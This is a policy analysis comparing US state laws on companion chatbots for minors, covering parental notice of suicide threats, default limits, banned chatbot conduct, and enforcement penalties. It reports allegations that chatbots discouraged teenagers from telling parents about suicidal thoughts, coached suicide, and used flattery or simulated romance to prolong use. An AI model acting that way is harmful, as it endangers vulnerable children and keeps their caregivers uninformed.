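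The duty to keep records may even discourage operators from warning parents. Under this section, an operator must keep records for three years if it has notified a parent of an imminent threat or knows of a death or serious self-harm, but not if it has only given the child a button for the 988 crisis line. Notifying a parent therefore requires a company to preserve what could become evidence against it, even if the child is never harmed. Most companies would probably not withhold a warning for this reason, but the simplest way to remove the incentive would be to start the duty whenever an operator determines that a threat is credible and imminent.

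### The settings that only a parent can change

Adam's Law sets four defaults for a child's account:

- no persistent memory of earlier conversations;
- no push notifications;
- no more than one hour in a single continuous session;
- no more than two hours a day across all the operator's companion chatbots.

A parent can adjust each of these in either direction. Parental controls must also let a parent shut off access completely for a child under 16. The law doesn't require this option for 16- and 17-year-olds, though an operator could offer it.

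The memory rule is the most complicated. For users aged 16 and 17, saved conversations that the user can reopen don't count as persistent memory, as long as the operator doesn't use them to build a lasting profile. This exception implies that saved conversations do count for a 14-year-old. An operator needs controls in place before it can turn on full memory for the older group, and these might stop the chatbot from returning to risky topics or limit the length of conversations. The law doesn't require such controls when a parent turns on memory for a younger child, which is odd, since a parent is unlikely to know whether a particular model becomes less safe as it remembers more.

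Even with memory off, operators may still keep information they need to protect the child, so a chatbot can take into account that a user talked about suicide yesterday. The exception is sensible because the warning signs of a crisis may be spread over several conversations.

The rule on notifications became stricter as the bill moved through the legislature. The April version would have blocked them by default only from midnight to 6 a.m. and during school hours on weekdays, according to the Senate committee's analysis. The enacted version blocks them all day unless a parent allows them.

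The time limits are easier to get around. The law doesn't define a continuous session, so it is unclear how long a child must stop before starting another hour. The daily limit applies separately to each operator, so a child with three companion apps could spend six hours a day on them. The limits also have no exception for emergencies. If a child reaches the limit while talking about suicide, the operator would have to end the ordinary conversation and would be wise to leave the crisis line on the screen.

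### What happens when no parent has linked an account?

A child can open an account without a parent's consent, and Adam's Law does not require a parent to link an account. If no parent does, the four defaults cannot be changed. The child gets the strictest version of the chatbot, but the operator has no linked parent to notify.

This arrangement suits the time limits well. It protects children whose parents have never heard of the app, without anyone having to find a settings page, and it gives teenagers who want more time a reason to involve a parent. But it gives them an equally good reason to pretend to be adults or to invent a parent. Adam's Law doesn't require an operator to check that the person behind a parent account is the child's parent. A 15-year-old with access to an adult's old tablet could perhaps open a second account, link it to her own and give herself permission.

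Some children have nobody who can change the settings. The law excludes the parents of emancipated youths, who are people under 18 legally freed from parental control, but still treats the youths as children. A 17-year-old who lives alone and supports herself would therefore be limited to two hours a day until she turned 18. Children in foster care may have a similar problem, since the law recognizes only parents and legal guardians, and a foster carer is often neither. Another state could avoid this by letting emancipated youths change their own settings and letting a court or child welfare agency name someone to act for a foster child.

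### Notice, consent and controls in the other states

None of the other four states requires a chatbot operator to notify a parent of a suicide threat, and Georgia is the only one whose chatbot law mentions tools for parents.

| State | Must the operator notify a parent of a suicide threat? | Does the state law require a parent's consent? | What can a parent control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | No; the operator can offer a direct link to 988 instead | No | Memory, notifications and time limits; access for children under 16 |
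| New York | No | No | The chatbot laws require no controls |
| Oregon | No | No | The chatbot law requires no controls |
| Georgia | No, but "escalation procedures" could include it | No | Screen time and account settings, through tools for "a minor or parent" |
| New Jersey | No chatbot law applies | No chatbot law applies | No controls for ordinary chatbots |

The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires many online services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. It applies in all five states, so the differences between their laws matter most for teenagers.

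In its press release on the signing of SB 540, the Georgia Senate says the law "mandates parental control tools for minors". The law's text is less clear. For accounts known to belong to children, an operator must offer reasonable tools "to a minor or parent" to manage screen time, privacy, notifications and safety settings, and to turn off any features that simulate a relationship. An operator could argue that it complies by giving the tools only to the child, who could then undo whatever a parent had asked for. The attorney general can issue guidance on "parental tools" and should reject that reading.

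Georgia's act also defines "parental controls" in nearly the same words as Adam's Law, as features that help a parent support a child's use through "usage limits, feature restrictions, or transparency tools", but it never uses the term again. The unused definition seems to be left over from a common source. The resemblance is poor evidence that Georgia copied California, because Georgia's legislature had passed SB 540 by 2 April, when California's bill was still waiting for its first committee hearings.

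The New York State Senate's bill would bar a chatbot from using what a child told it about personal matters or health more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session. Parents could not lift the ban. Families would have less choice than under California's default for chatbot memory, but a child could not get around the ban by posing as a parent.

The ban lacks California's exception for information needed to keep the child safe, so an operator might worry about using a child's talk of suicide from the day before when responding today. A separate safety system that only alerts staff may well fall outside the ban, and the attorney general could confirm this by rule. New York's earlier law, passed in 2025, did not include parental controls, and Assemblyman Keith Brown told Newsday at the time that he wished it had.

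According to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), Connecticut's and Rhode Island's laws also cover threats to harm other people, while Adam's Law requires operators to act only on threats of suicide or self-harm. If a boy told a chatbot that he planned to attack a classmate, Adam's Law would not require notice to his parents. MultiState did not identify parental notice as a common feature of state chatbot laws.

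The furthest-reaching proposal on parental consent is the *CHATBOT Act*, a U.S. Senate bill that has not become law. It would require family accounts before children could use AI chatbots and verifiable parental consent before teenagers could. California's law lets teenagers start alone on restricted settings. The federal requirement would make linked accounts much more common, but it would also exclude teenagers whose parents are absent, are hostile or struggle with paperwork.

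### A 14-year-old with a plan

Suppose a 14-year-old opens her own account on a companion app and never links a parent. On a Tuesday in October 2027, she writes that she has a plan to kill herself that Friday. The app meets the definition in every chatbot law, and its operator knows her age.

In California, the operator must refer her to a crisis service. Because she has no linked parent to notify, it must also give her a direct connection to 988 if it determines that the threat is credible and imminent. The law leaves open whether a plan for Friday is "imminent" on Tuesday. The operator doesn't have to contact her family, her school or the police. If she survived a serious attempt and later told the chatbot about it, the operator would have to notify a parent if practicable. It might not know who her parents are, though a payment record could help if one of them paid for the app.

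Oregon's law requires more of the operator in the conversation that follows. The operator must use evidence-based methods to detect suicidal thoughts and give a teenager who expresses them contact information and a link for 988. For users under 25, it can instead offer a referral to a youthline, where other young people provide support. If the teenager ignores the referral and keeps talking about suicide, the operator's protocol must provide further intervention based on clinical best practices. This requirement is useful because a distressed teenager may not call a number the first time she sees it, but it leaves the choice of intervention to the operator and does not mention parents.

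Georgia's law requires the operator to refer her to 988 or a comparable service and to have "escalation procedures for repeated or severe crisis indicators". A suicide plan with a date should count as severe. The law doesn't specify whether escalation means messaging a parent, having staff review the case or just showing a larger banner.

New York's 2025 law would require the operator to refer her to crisis services, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). The 2026 law also bars the chatbot from encouraging her to keep their conversations secret or discouraging her from seeking help from a suitable adult. That could make her parents more likely to find out, but only if she decides to tell them.

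New Jersey has no chatbot law that requires the app to respond. If the app let users publish their own characters, the Kids Code might cover it. Mayer Brown notes that providers under that law must restrict notifications between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., but that wouldn't help her on Tuesday.

So the girl's parents might not find out in any of the five states, and California's law would produce much the same result as Oregon's or Georgia's. In California, a linked account would make her parents more likely to find out only if the operator chose to use it.

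Some legislators have proposed interrupting the conversation when a user is in crisis. Oregon's original bill would have required the chatbot to stop immediately when a user expressed suicidal intent, but the enacted law dropped this. In California, a separate 2026 bill, AB 1988, proposed a pause after a second serious crisis message within 72 hours, according to the Assembly Health Committee's analysis on LegiScan. The pause would last 20 minutes, according to the Senate committee's account of the bill. An interruption could save a life if the chatbot is making things worse. It could also feel like rejection to a child who has just told someone about suicidal thoughts for the first time, which is a good reason to connect her with a person before ending the chat.

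### Do companies already do this, and do parents use it?

The large companies had begun offering parental controls before Adam's Law passed. OpenAI introduced them for ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. A parent and a teenager could link their accounts, and the parent could set quiet hours and turn off memory, voice and image generation. If OpenAI's software detected possible self-harm, a small team of trained staff would review the conversation and contact the parent if they saw signs of acute distress. OpenAI was already offering the notice that California later made optional. But the teenager could unlink the accounts at any time, and the parent would only get a message about it. Under Adam's Law, unlinking would at least return the teenager's account to the strict defaults.

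Meta announced in October 2025 that parents would be able to turn off teenagers' private chats with its AI characters, block particular characters and see the topics their children discussed. In January 2026, it suspended teenagers' access to the characters while it worked on a new version. Character.AI had started sending parents a weekly summary of how long their child spent on the service and which characters the child talked to, but only if the child invited them. In late 2025, it ended open-ended chats for users under 18, after a transition that began with a limit of two hours a day.

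When the Computer & Communications Industry Association asked Governor Kemp to veto Georgia's bill, it argued that its members had already designed parental tools (CCIA, 2026). The largest companies have, but offering these tools does not ensure that parents use them.

Evan Spiegel, the chief executive of Snap, told a Senate committee in January 2024 that Snapchat had about 20 million teenage users in the United States and that about 400,000 of them, or 2%, had linked their accounts to a parent's. If teenagers linked their chatbot accounts at a similar rate, a rule that depended on linked accounts would miss about 98% of them, even if it made notice compulsory.

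More parents may link to their children's accounts on chatbots than on Snapchat. Snapchat worked well for a teenager who never linked a parent, whereas a teenager in California will need a linked parent to get a third hour of chatbot use. Adam's Law also requires operators to promote parental controls with reminders and tutorials. Still, the low rate of linking on Snapchat is a strong argument for California's decision to make protective settings the default, because defaults also protect children whose parents never open the email.

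### False alarms and missed children

Alerts also depend on software that can tell a child in danger from one who is writing a sad story, quoting a song or exaggerating about homework. When OpenAI introduced its alerts, it acknowledged that some would be false alarms. Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist who tested the controls that week, found that he could escape them by logging out and opening a new account, and that an alert about a suicidal conversation took about a day to reach him.

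Even good software will produce many false alarms, because most children are not suicidal in any given week. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If the same rate held on a service with a million child users, 1,500 would be at risk each week. Software that caught nine in ten of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the other children would find 1,350, miss 150 and wrongly flag about 10,000, so almost nine in ten alerts would be false. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1%, about four in ten would be false.

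OpenAI's estimate covers users of all ages, and credible, imminent threats are rarer than conversations with signs of planning, so false alarms are a bigger problem for parental notice. Human reviewers can remove many of them, but review takes time and lets strangers read some of a child's most private writing. Parents who get several mistaken warnings may ignore a real one, and a child who wrote a dark poem may be frightened by the response.

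Legislators will have trouble judging how well the alerts work. The referral counts that California, Oregon and Georgia require don't show how many alerts were wrong, or how many children came to harm when no alert had been sent. A state that made parental notice mandatory would have good reason to ask for error rates too.

### Should a chatbot keep a child's secret?

The main objection to parental notice is that some parents may harm their children because of what they learn. Californians have already had a similar debate about schools. The California Legislative LGBTQ Caucus argued in a fact sheet on a bill to protect LGBTQ students that some young people are not safe being themselves at home. Assemblymember Chris Ward warned, in remarks transcribed by CalMatters, that some are "exposed to serious harm if prematurely forced to reveal their identity".

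They were discussing whether schools should tell parents about a student's sexuality or gender. Silence about a suicide plan is much more dangerous, because the child may die within hours. But the same concern applies, because a suicidal child will often explain why she is desperate, and the reason may be something she has hidden from her parents or something one of them has done to her.

Adam's Law tries to protect children from dangerous parents by making an exception for notices that risk serious harm. But an operator can apply the exception only if the child has revealed the danger, and many abused children don't. The law also lets operators offer a crisis line instead of alerting a parent. A careful lawyer would always recommend the crisis line, because alerting a violent father may break the law, while offering only 988 complies with it even if loving parents are awake in the next room.

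The other concern is that children will stop confiding in anyone or anything that might report them. Adam's Law requires operators to warn children with linked accounts that a parent may receive a notice. There is evidence of this effect in health care. Diane Reddy and colleagues surveyed 950 girls at family planning clinics in Wisconsin for a 2002 article in the medical journal JAMA. Of these girls, 59% said they would stop using some or all of the clinics' sexual health services, or delay tests or treatment, if their parents had to be told they were seeking prescription contraceptives.

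That survey asked girls what they expected to do, and it was about contraception, which is not an emergency. A child who avoids a clinic also loses access to a nurse, but one who stops confiding in a companion app may lose very little. She might turn to a person instead, or she might move to an app with no safeguards. Nobody can say with much confidence which would be more common.

The case for telling parents is that, unlike a hotline, they can stay with the child overnight, remove dangerous items from the house and drive to a hospital. Therapists who treat teenagers commonly promise them privacy except when there is a serious danger, and explain this at the start. A rule for chatbots could follow the same practice. Adam Raine's case also shows why many parents want to be told. According to the Senate committee's analysis on LegiScan, the chatbot allegedly convinced him not to leave signs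 that might have alerted his parents to his suicidal thoughts.

For children with linked accounts, the arguments favor notifying the parent by default, because these children know about the link and have had a warning, and the threat must be both credible and imminent. The operator could still withhold the notice if it recorded a specific reason to fear that telling the parent would endanger the child, and it would have to provide the direct connection to 988 in every case. For the many children without a linked parent, a compulsory notice would be mostly symbolic. Oregon's requirement that operators take further steps when a child keeps talking about suicide would probably help them more.

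Adam's Law doesn't prescribe what a notice to a parent must say, so the notice doesn't have to reveal the conversation. An operator can write that a child may be at risk of suicide and explain how to help, without mentioning other things the child discussed, such as a girlfriend or grades. OpenAI took a similar approach in 2025, when it promised to share only what a parent needed to keep a teenager safe.

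That privacy may not last, however. Once the operator has notified a parent, it must keep the conversation for at least three years, and Adam's Law leaves parents free to request a child's personal information under California's general privacy law. A parent who receives an alert might therefore be able to request the transcript the next day. The legislature told operators to leave details that would endanger the child out of the alert, but it set no such rule for the transcript and left that question to the privacy law.

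## What may a chatbot not do with a child, and who can enforce the rules?

When no parent has linked an account, a child's safety depends mostly on how the chatbot behaves. The four states with companion chatbot laws restrict much of the same behavior, but they differ on how strict an operator's duty is and who can sue over a violation.

Adam's Law requires operators to take "reasonable measures" to prevent fourteen kinds of conduct toward a child. New York's 2026 law prohibits providing a child with any of twelve categories of "unsafe AI companion features". Suppose a company trains its model not to flirt with children, tests it and filters its replies, but the chatbot still tells a 13-year-old that it is in love with her. The company has a good defense in California because it took reasonable measures, but New York's law has no such defense. California prosecutors can also seek penalties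 only for negligent or intentional violations.

In New York, the company could argue instead that one stray reply is not a "design feature". The attorney general could answer that the law covers features that produce a forbidden output "at any point" in a conversation. If a court accepted that answer, New York's standard would be close to the one in AB 1064, the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025.

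### The lists side by side

The table compares the restrictions in GovBuddy's copy of Adam's Law with those in the texts from the New York State Senate, the Oregon Legislative Assembly and the Georgia General Assembly.

| Subject | California | New York | Oregon | Georgia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's duty | Reasonable measures | Outright ban | Mostly reasonable measures | Mostly reasonable measures |
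| Suicide and self-harm | Encouraging it | Endorsing, promoting or facilitating it | Encouraging it, with users of any age | Encouraging it |
| Drugs, alcohol, disordered eating | Encouraging them | Endorsing, promoting or facilitating them | Not listed | Not listed |
| Harm to other people | Encouraging physical or severe emotional harm | Not listed | Not listed | Encouraging significant physical injury, under the crisis protocol |
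| Sexual content | Obscene or abusive material, including deepfakes | Sexually explicit conduct or abuse material | Explicit images; suggesting sexual conduct | Explicit images; suggesting sexual conduct; sexual objectification |
| Relationships | Simulating romantic interest; claiming a special understanding of the child | Implying any personal relationship | Simulating romantic interest; sexual innuendo | Simulating a romantic or sexual relationship |
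| Claims about itself | Being human, sentient, conscious or capable of emotion | Being human or alive, or having human emotions | Explicitly claiming to be human or sentient | Explicitly claiming to be human or sentient |
| Praise | Praise or flattery out of proportion to the context | Any flattery or sycophancy | Affirmations meant to reinforce behavior or prolong use | Excessive praise designed to deepen attachment or prolong use |
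| Secrecy | Discouraging a child from taking concerns to an adult; hiding use | Encouraging secrecy, isolation or not seeking help | Not listed | Encouraging secrets from trusted adults, or isolation |
| Emotional reliance | Encouraging reliance for emotional support | Emotional appeals; unprompted questions about feelings | Simulating dependence on the child | Encouraging exclusive reliance for emotional support |
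| Prolonging use | Discouraging breaks; suggesting frequent return | Putting engagement ahead of safety | Guilt or loneliness when the child tries to leave | Guilt or loneliness when the child tries to leave; discouraging breaks |
| Money | Asking for gifts or purchases to keep up the relationship; unlawful advertising | Not listed | Not listed | Asking for gifts or purchases to keep up the relationship |
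| Health care | Diagnosis or treatment, except by regulated medical devices | Implying a professional relationship | Not listed | Deliberately claiming a license the operator lacks |
| Opinions | Not listed | Anything framed as a personal opinion | Not listed | Not listed |

All four states restrict sexual content, simulated romance, claims to be human and content that encourages self-harm. New York has the strictest rules on relationships. A chatbot could break them just by calling itself a 12-year-old's friend. California's list would allow this if the chatbot did not claim a special understanding of her or encourage her to rely on it for support.

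New York's list is also stricter about role-play. It covers outputs suggesting that the chatbot is "a real or fictional individual or character that is human". A general assistant that plays Abraham Lincoln for a history lesson seems to fit that description, even if the pupil asked it to and knows it isn't Lincoln. California bars a chatbot from claiming to be human, which probably doesn't cover playing a part on request.

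But New York's list has some gaps. California's list covers a chatbot that urges a boy to beat up a classmate, while New York's doesn't clearly do so. New York's attorney general can add features by regulation, but only ones that simulate companionship or deceive minors, so encouragement of violence would be hard to add. California also makes clear that its conduct rules don't stop a chatbot from giving children age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect or bullying. New York has no equivalent clause, so a cautious operator might refuse to explain sexual abuse to a child who needed to understand it.

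Oregon's rule on romance is poorly drafted because it appears under a duty to prevent statements that would make a reasonable person believe they were talking to a human, "including" statements that simulate romantic interest. An operator could argue that a chatbot may flirt with a 15-year-old as long as it keeps reminding her that it is software. A family could reply that the legislature treated simulated romance as misleading in itself. Georgia avoids this dispute by putting romance in a separate list.

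California took part of its list from elsewhere. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) compares SB 243 with Oregon's law and the one Washington's governor signed in March, and judges SB 243 the most limited of the three. Adam's Law catches up partly by using the same language as other states. Like Washington's and Georgia's laws, it restricts requests for spending "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". California may have taken the phrase from Washington, or all three states may have used a common source, so a 2027 bill containing it would not show that its author had copied Adam's Law.

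### A tutor that says it is proud

Suppose a 12-year-old finally passes a test on fractions, and her tutoring chatbot tells her, "I'm proud of you." The chatbot also chats with her about her day, so California's definition covers it.

If a chatbot tutor tells a child it is proud of them for a hard-won pass, the main problem in California is that pride is an emotion, and the chatbot may not claim to be capable of emotion. The flattery rule matters less because the praise is proportionate to the context. The same praise after every correct answer would be harder to defend. Still, one such sentence would not put the operator in breach if it had taken reasonable measures to prevent claims of emotion.

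In New York, the reply could fall into as many as four categories. It suggests that the chatbot has human emotions. It implies a personal relationship or an authority figure's role, since usually parents and teachers say this to a child. It also sounds like a personal opinion. An official might call it flattery too, though that category fits least well because she passed.

The operator could try a factual version, such as "You got eight out of ten, up from five last week." California should allow this if a parent has let the tutor remember last week's session. In New York, it might break the ban on using personal matters from an earlier session if a test score counts as "personal to the user". "Eight of your ten answers are correct" is safe in both states, but a discouraged child may want something warmer.

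Oregon exempts a tutor whose sole purpose is education, though this tutor may chat too much to qualify. If Oregon's law applied, the operator would have to prevent a "system of rewards or affirmations" meant to reinforce behavior. A teacher's praise usually has that purpose, but a single remark is hardly a system. Georgia's rule is the easiest to satisfy because it covers only excessive praise designed to deepen emotional attachment or prolong use.

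Georgia's wording comes closest to describing the danger, which is praise that keeps a lonely child talking to a machine. But an official would have to prove what the operator designed the praise to do, perhaps from internal emails or test results. New York's wording requires no proof of purpose, so it avoids that problem but also forbids some harmless kindness.

### Is New York's law the strongest in the country?

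Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored the law, called it "the strongest law in the country" of its kind when Hochul signed it, LaCasse reported. Jim Steyer, the chief executive of Common Sense Media, told the Associated Press that it was "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country", according to Levy. In September, Newsom's office had already called California's new laws the strongest.

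Steyer's opinion deserves more weight than Bores's because Common Sense Media helped create the framework that Adam's Law builds on, so he had good reason to prefer California's law. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group, also praised New York's bill as "the strongest youth AI protections in the country", but that was in June, before California's law was final.

The main criticism comes from Justine Gluck, who wrote the comparison of Oregon, Washington and California for the Future of Privacy Forum. She told the Associated Press that several of New York's categories are broadly worded or undefined. In her view, this leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" and could complicate enforcement. The tutor example supports her point. The law doesn't define flattery, sycophancy, a personal opinion or a personal relationship.

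One of the vaguest rules could make children less safe. New York bans unprompted questions about a user's emotions that go beyond a direct response to a prompt. If a girl writes that she can't take it anymore, asking whether she is thinking of hurting herself is probably a direct response. If she only mentions that she has stopped sleeping and given away her guitar, the same question is less clearly a direct response, though a good counselor would ask it.

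The Business Council of New York State had a broader objection. It wrote in May that the bill as drafted "would effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. That seems exaggerated, since a company can offer children a plain, factual chatbot without the listed features. But some companies may find it easier to exclude children than to remove all opinion and warmth from a general assistant.

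The bill's sponsors don't appear to have answered Gluck publicly. The best available answer is that Attorney General Letitia James, whose office helped develop the bill, can write rules to clarify the categories. Broad wording also makes evasion harder, because a company could get around a narrow ban by deleting the phrase "I love you" from a chatbot that otherwise behaves like a girlfriend. California's law also has vague terms, such as praise that is "disproportionate to the context", although its reasonable measures standard makes a company less likely to be penalized for misreading them.

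New York's legislature may also revise the state's list. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) notes that an approval memo accompanied Hochul's signature. New York governors often use these memos to record amendments that legislators have agreed to pass later.

New York's law is stricter than California's about what a chatbot may say to a child, and it covers more chatbots. But it doesn't require audits, risk assessments, parental controls or time limits. New York's law would better suit a parent who worries most about a chatbot acting as their child's boyfriend, while California's would better suit one who worries about their child chatting late at night.

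### Who can bring a case, and how much could it cost?

In California, the Attorney General, district attorneys and some city and county attorneys can sue an operator. They can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. For example, an operator that negligently failed to take reasonable measures against simulated romance could face a penalty of up to $5 million if the violation affected 1,000 children, or up to $15 million if it was intentional.

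Those totals are for a single violation. An operator that also ignored the time limits for the same 1,000 children could face twice as much. It is unclear which children count as "affected". Prosecutors could argue that the failure affected every child who used the unsafe chatbot, while the operator would count only those the chatbot flirted with.

| State | Officials who can sue under the law | Can families sue under it? | Highest penalty for one violation affecting 1,000 children |
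|---|---|---|---|
| California | Attorney General and local prosecutors | Yes, for actual harm and over certain duties | $5 million if negligent, $15 million if intentional |
| New York | Attorney general | No | $25 million, if each child counts as a separate violation |
| Oregon | None | Yes | No penalty, but at least $1 million in damages if all 1,000 sued and won |
| Georgia | Attorney general | No express right | $10 million for each day, if the violation is knowing |
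| New Jersey | No chatbot law | No chatbot law | No chatbot law |

New York's maximum is $25,000 per violation, but its law doesn't define a violation. The total could be far higher than $25 million if each forbidden reply counted separately, or $25,000 if providing one unsafe feature to everyone counted as a single violation. Georgia's law is much clearer because it counts each day as a separate violation for each affected user. A knowing violation that affected 1,000 children for 30 days could cost up to $300 million there, which makes Georgia's penalties potentially the harshest of the four.

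Georgia's attorney general can give a first-time violator 30 days to fix a problem, but not in cases of knowing misconduct, sexual exploitation of a minor or misconduct related to self-harm. Because the $10,000 penalty applies only to knowing violations, the grace period would mostly protect companies from claims for damages and court orders.

These are maximums, and a judge could impose much less. The same penalty would affect companies very differently. A $15 million penalty is 0.3% of yearly revenue for an operator that takes in $5 billion, but more than a third for a romance app that takes in $40 million.

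A court order may matter more to a large company than a penalty. In California, only the Attorney General is expressly authorized to seek an order requiring the operator to change its chatbot, so a district attorney may be able to win penalties without getting the product changed. But penalties go to the office that brought the case, which gives local prosecutors a reason to bring cases.

New York's attorney general can seek an order against an operator that seems about to violate the law. The state can also ask a court to take away a company's profits. Gioino (2026) reported in *New York just banned AI chatbots from pretending to be human* that New York can force companies to destroy unlawfully collected data and the AI models trained on it. Losing a model could cost a company far more than $25,000 per violation, but this remedy would probably be rare because it applies only when data was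 collected unlawfully, and most of the law concerns what chatbots say, not how companies collect data.

Under New York's law, a court must hold affiliated companies, such as a parent and its subsidiary, liable together if they purposely and unreasonably arranged their structure to avoid liability and this would prevent the state from recovering what they owe. The law also voids contract terms that try to waive or shift liability under it, including those in an operator's terms of service.

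### When families can sue

Before Adam's Law, a Californian harmed by a violation of SB 243 could claim actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever was greater. Adam's Law has no such minimum. A child must have suffered actual harm, and damages are limited to what that harm justifies. The child can also obtain legal costs and a court order. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress.

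Families can sue over the crisis protocol, usage reminders and other safeguards, default settings, AI notices and the fourteen kinds of conduct. They can't sue over age checks, risk assessments, audits or the sale of a child's data. They also can't sue over the duty to preserve conversations after a death, although a bereaved family would have the strongest interest in enforcing it.

SB 243's $1,000 minimum will still apply to the duties that remain in that law, including the suicide protocol. Adam's Law also leaves other legal claims intact, so parents in the Raines' position could sue for wrongful death under ordinary law and cite a violation of Adam's Law as further evidence of carelessness.

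Oregon leaves enforcement entirely to people who suffer a loss or injury. Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law* confirms that the attorney general has no power to enforce the statute. An injured user can recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law doesn't define a violation, so it's unclear whether a child who received 50 romantic messages could claim $1,000 or $50,000.

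Baker Botts' *Oregon SB 1546* argues that lawsuits by users change the choice companies face to "prevent or pay". The point is sound, but the law firm overstates it by suggesting that any user can sue, when only those who have suffered some injury can. Oregon's approach is also weak because no official can use the law to step in if nobody sues. A 14-year-old who enjoys her chatbot's declarations of love won't complain about them, and her parents may never see them.

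Suppose her parents do find the messages. She is embarrassed and upset for a few weeks, but she needs no treatment and loses no money. In Oregon, the family could claim at least $1,000 if a court accepted that her distress was an injury. In California, her distress would probably not be serious enough for the family to sue, so her parents would have to persuade a prosecutor to act. In New York, they could complain through a website that the attorney general must maintain. According to Bot Mutiny, New York's bill originally let injured users sue for punitive damages, but the enacted version leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

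Georgia's law doesn't expressly let families sue, but it preserves "any other remedy available at law or equity". A family could still bring an ordinary negligence or product liability claim. The attorney general can seek compensatory damages as well as penalties, though the law doesn't specify whether that money would go to the children.

If New Jersey's Kids Code covered ordinary chatbots, it would give families some of the best remedies of the five states. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that the law lets a parent sue on behalf of an injured child for $5,000 per violation or three times the actual damages, whichever is greater. The parent can also seek punitive damages for reckless and knowing violations. As introduced, the New Jersey Legislature's *NJ A4732*, a bill on AI companions, would set a civil penalty of $15,000 per violation.

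### The eight-state suit against OpenAI

States can sue a chatbot company without a law like California's. Levy reported that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults in violation of consumer protection laws. These laws predate chatbots and generally forbid unfair or deceptive business practices.

Iowa alleged that ChatGPT feeds users' paranoia, gives them unsafe medical advice and coaches them in suicide and violence, according to Gioino. Arizona alleged that it pushes teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities. OpenAI responded that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model.

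The suit weakens one argument for copying Adam's Law, that states are powerless without it. New Jersey officials, for example, could try to use the state's Consumer Fraud Act against a chatbot company. Consumer protection laws also cover adults, whom most of Adam's Law doesn't cover. A legislator whose state attorney general is already suing OpenAI may feel less pressure to pass a long, complicated bill.

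But to win their lawsuits, the states will have to persuade courts that general words such as "unfair" and "deceptive" fit what a chatbot told a child. The states can compare OpenAI's many public statements about safety with its product. A small romance app that promises nothing would be harder to accuse of deception, though a state could still call its conduct unfair.

A specific law would make some of these cases simpler. Arizona's allegation that ChatGPT discourages teenagers from telling their parents closely matches an item on both California's and New York's lists. Under Adam's Law, a prosecutor could ask what the operator had done to prevent such replies and whether those measures were reasonable. In New York, the attorney general might need little evidence beyond the conversations.

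The bigger difference is timing. A consumer protection case usually follows months or years of complaints and, in the worst cases, a death. From July 2027, an operator that releases a new chatbot to children in California without a risk assessment will break Adam's Law immediately, even if the chatbot hasn't hurt anyone.

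## Are other states and companies following California?

States passed many chatbot laws in 2026, but few can be responses to Adam's Law, which came late in the year. The evidence on whether others are copying California therefore comes mainly from pending bills and from how earlier California laws spread.

### How many bills, and by whose count?

According to Baker Botts' *AI Chatbot Regulation* (2026), 78 chatbot bills were introduced in 27 states in the first weeks of 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* counted 98 in 34 states in August (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) and nearly 126 in 37 states in mid-November (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026). *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids* (Tulfo and Liu, 2026) gives a broader count of 464 bills, taken from the National Conference of State Legislatures, which dates back to 2025 and includes bills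 on AI in health care.

Legislators may have consulted Adam's Law when writing a few of the bills added to the tally since August. But most legislatures were out of session by then, and the tally may also have grown because its editors found older bills.

Some counts of enacted chatbot laws mix 2025 and 2026. Gluck and Fryc's August list has 16 laws, but Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) shows that five of them date from 2025. The other 11, all from 2026, come from Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. Adam's Law and New York's October law bring the 2026 total to at least 13. MultiState lists twelve states as having enacted companion chatbot laws in the first half of 2026, but the California and New York laws it counts are from 2025.

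None of the other 12 laws can have copied the final version of Adam's Law. Governors had signed the 11 laws on the August list before Newsom signed Adam's Law, and New York's legislature had passed its ban on unsafe features in June.

Both Republicans and Democrats are writing chatbot bills. Democrats had introduced 53% of the bills the Future of Privacy Forum tracked early in the year, and Republicans 46%. Support from both parties helps chatbot rules in general, but it may not make Idaho or Nebraska more willing to adopt a bill associated with California. Both states' legislatures have already passed their own.

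### New Jersey's pending bills

New Jersey legislators seem to have taken their main chatbot proposals from sources other than California. The state is a useful test of California's influence because it has no chatbot law and its legislative session runs until January 2028, so its bills will still be pending when most other states have to start over with new ones.

One of them, A5607, passed the Assembly Public Safety and Preparedness Committee on 19 October 2026 (Pizarro, 2026, *Assembly Committee Passes Chatbot User Protection Bill*). The bill would treat chatbots as products under product liability law, require providers to assess them every month for risks to users, and restrict what providers do with people's conversations. Users harmed by certain violations could sue for $5,000 per violation or their actual damages, whichever is greater.

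New Jersey's A5607 follows *People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model text that Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026) published in January for three advocacy groups: the Consumer Federation of America, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Fairplay. Both texts restrict the use of personal data from outside the conversation unless it is "necessary to fulfill an express request made by a user" who has consented. Both also require monthly risk assessments under rules from the attorney general. The sponsors made some changes, such as cutting the maximum time a provider can normally keep a conversation from ten years to two. The Consumer Federation of America also urged the committee to pass the bill.

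Unlike Adam's Law, the model text by Winters and colleagues protects users of every age. It makes a provider liable for injuries its chatbot causes even if the provider "exercised all reasonable care", whereas the conduct rules in Adam's Law require only reasonable measures. The model text also requires a parent's consent before a provider processes the conversations of someone it knows, or should know, is a child, and lets each state set the age limit at 13 or 18. It does not require outside audits or parental controls.

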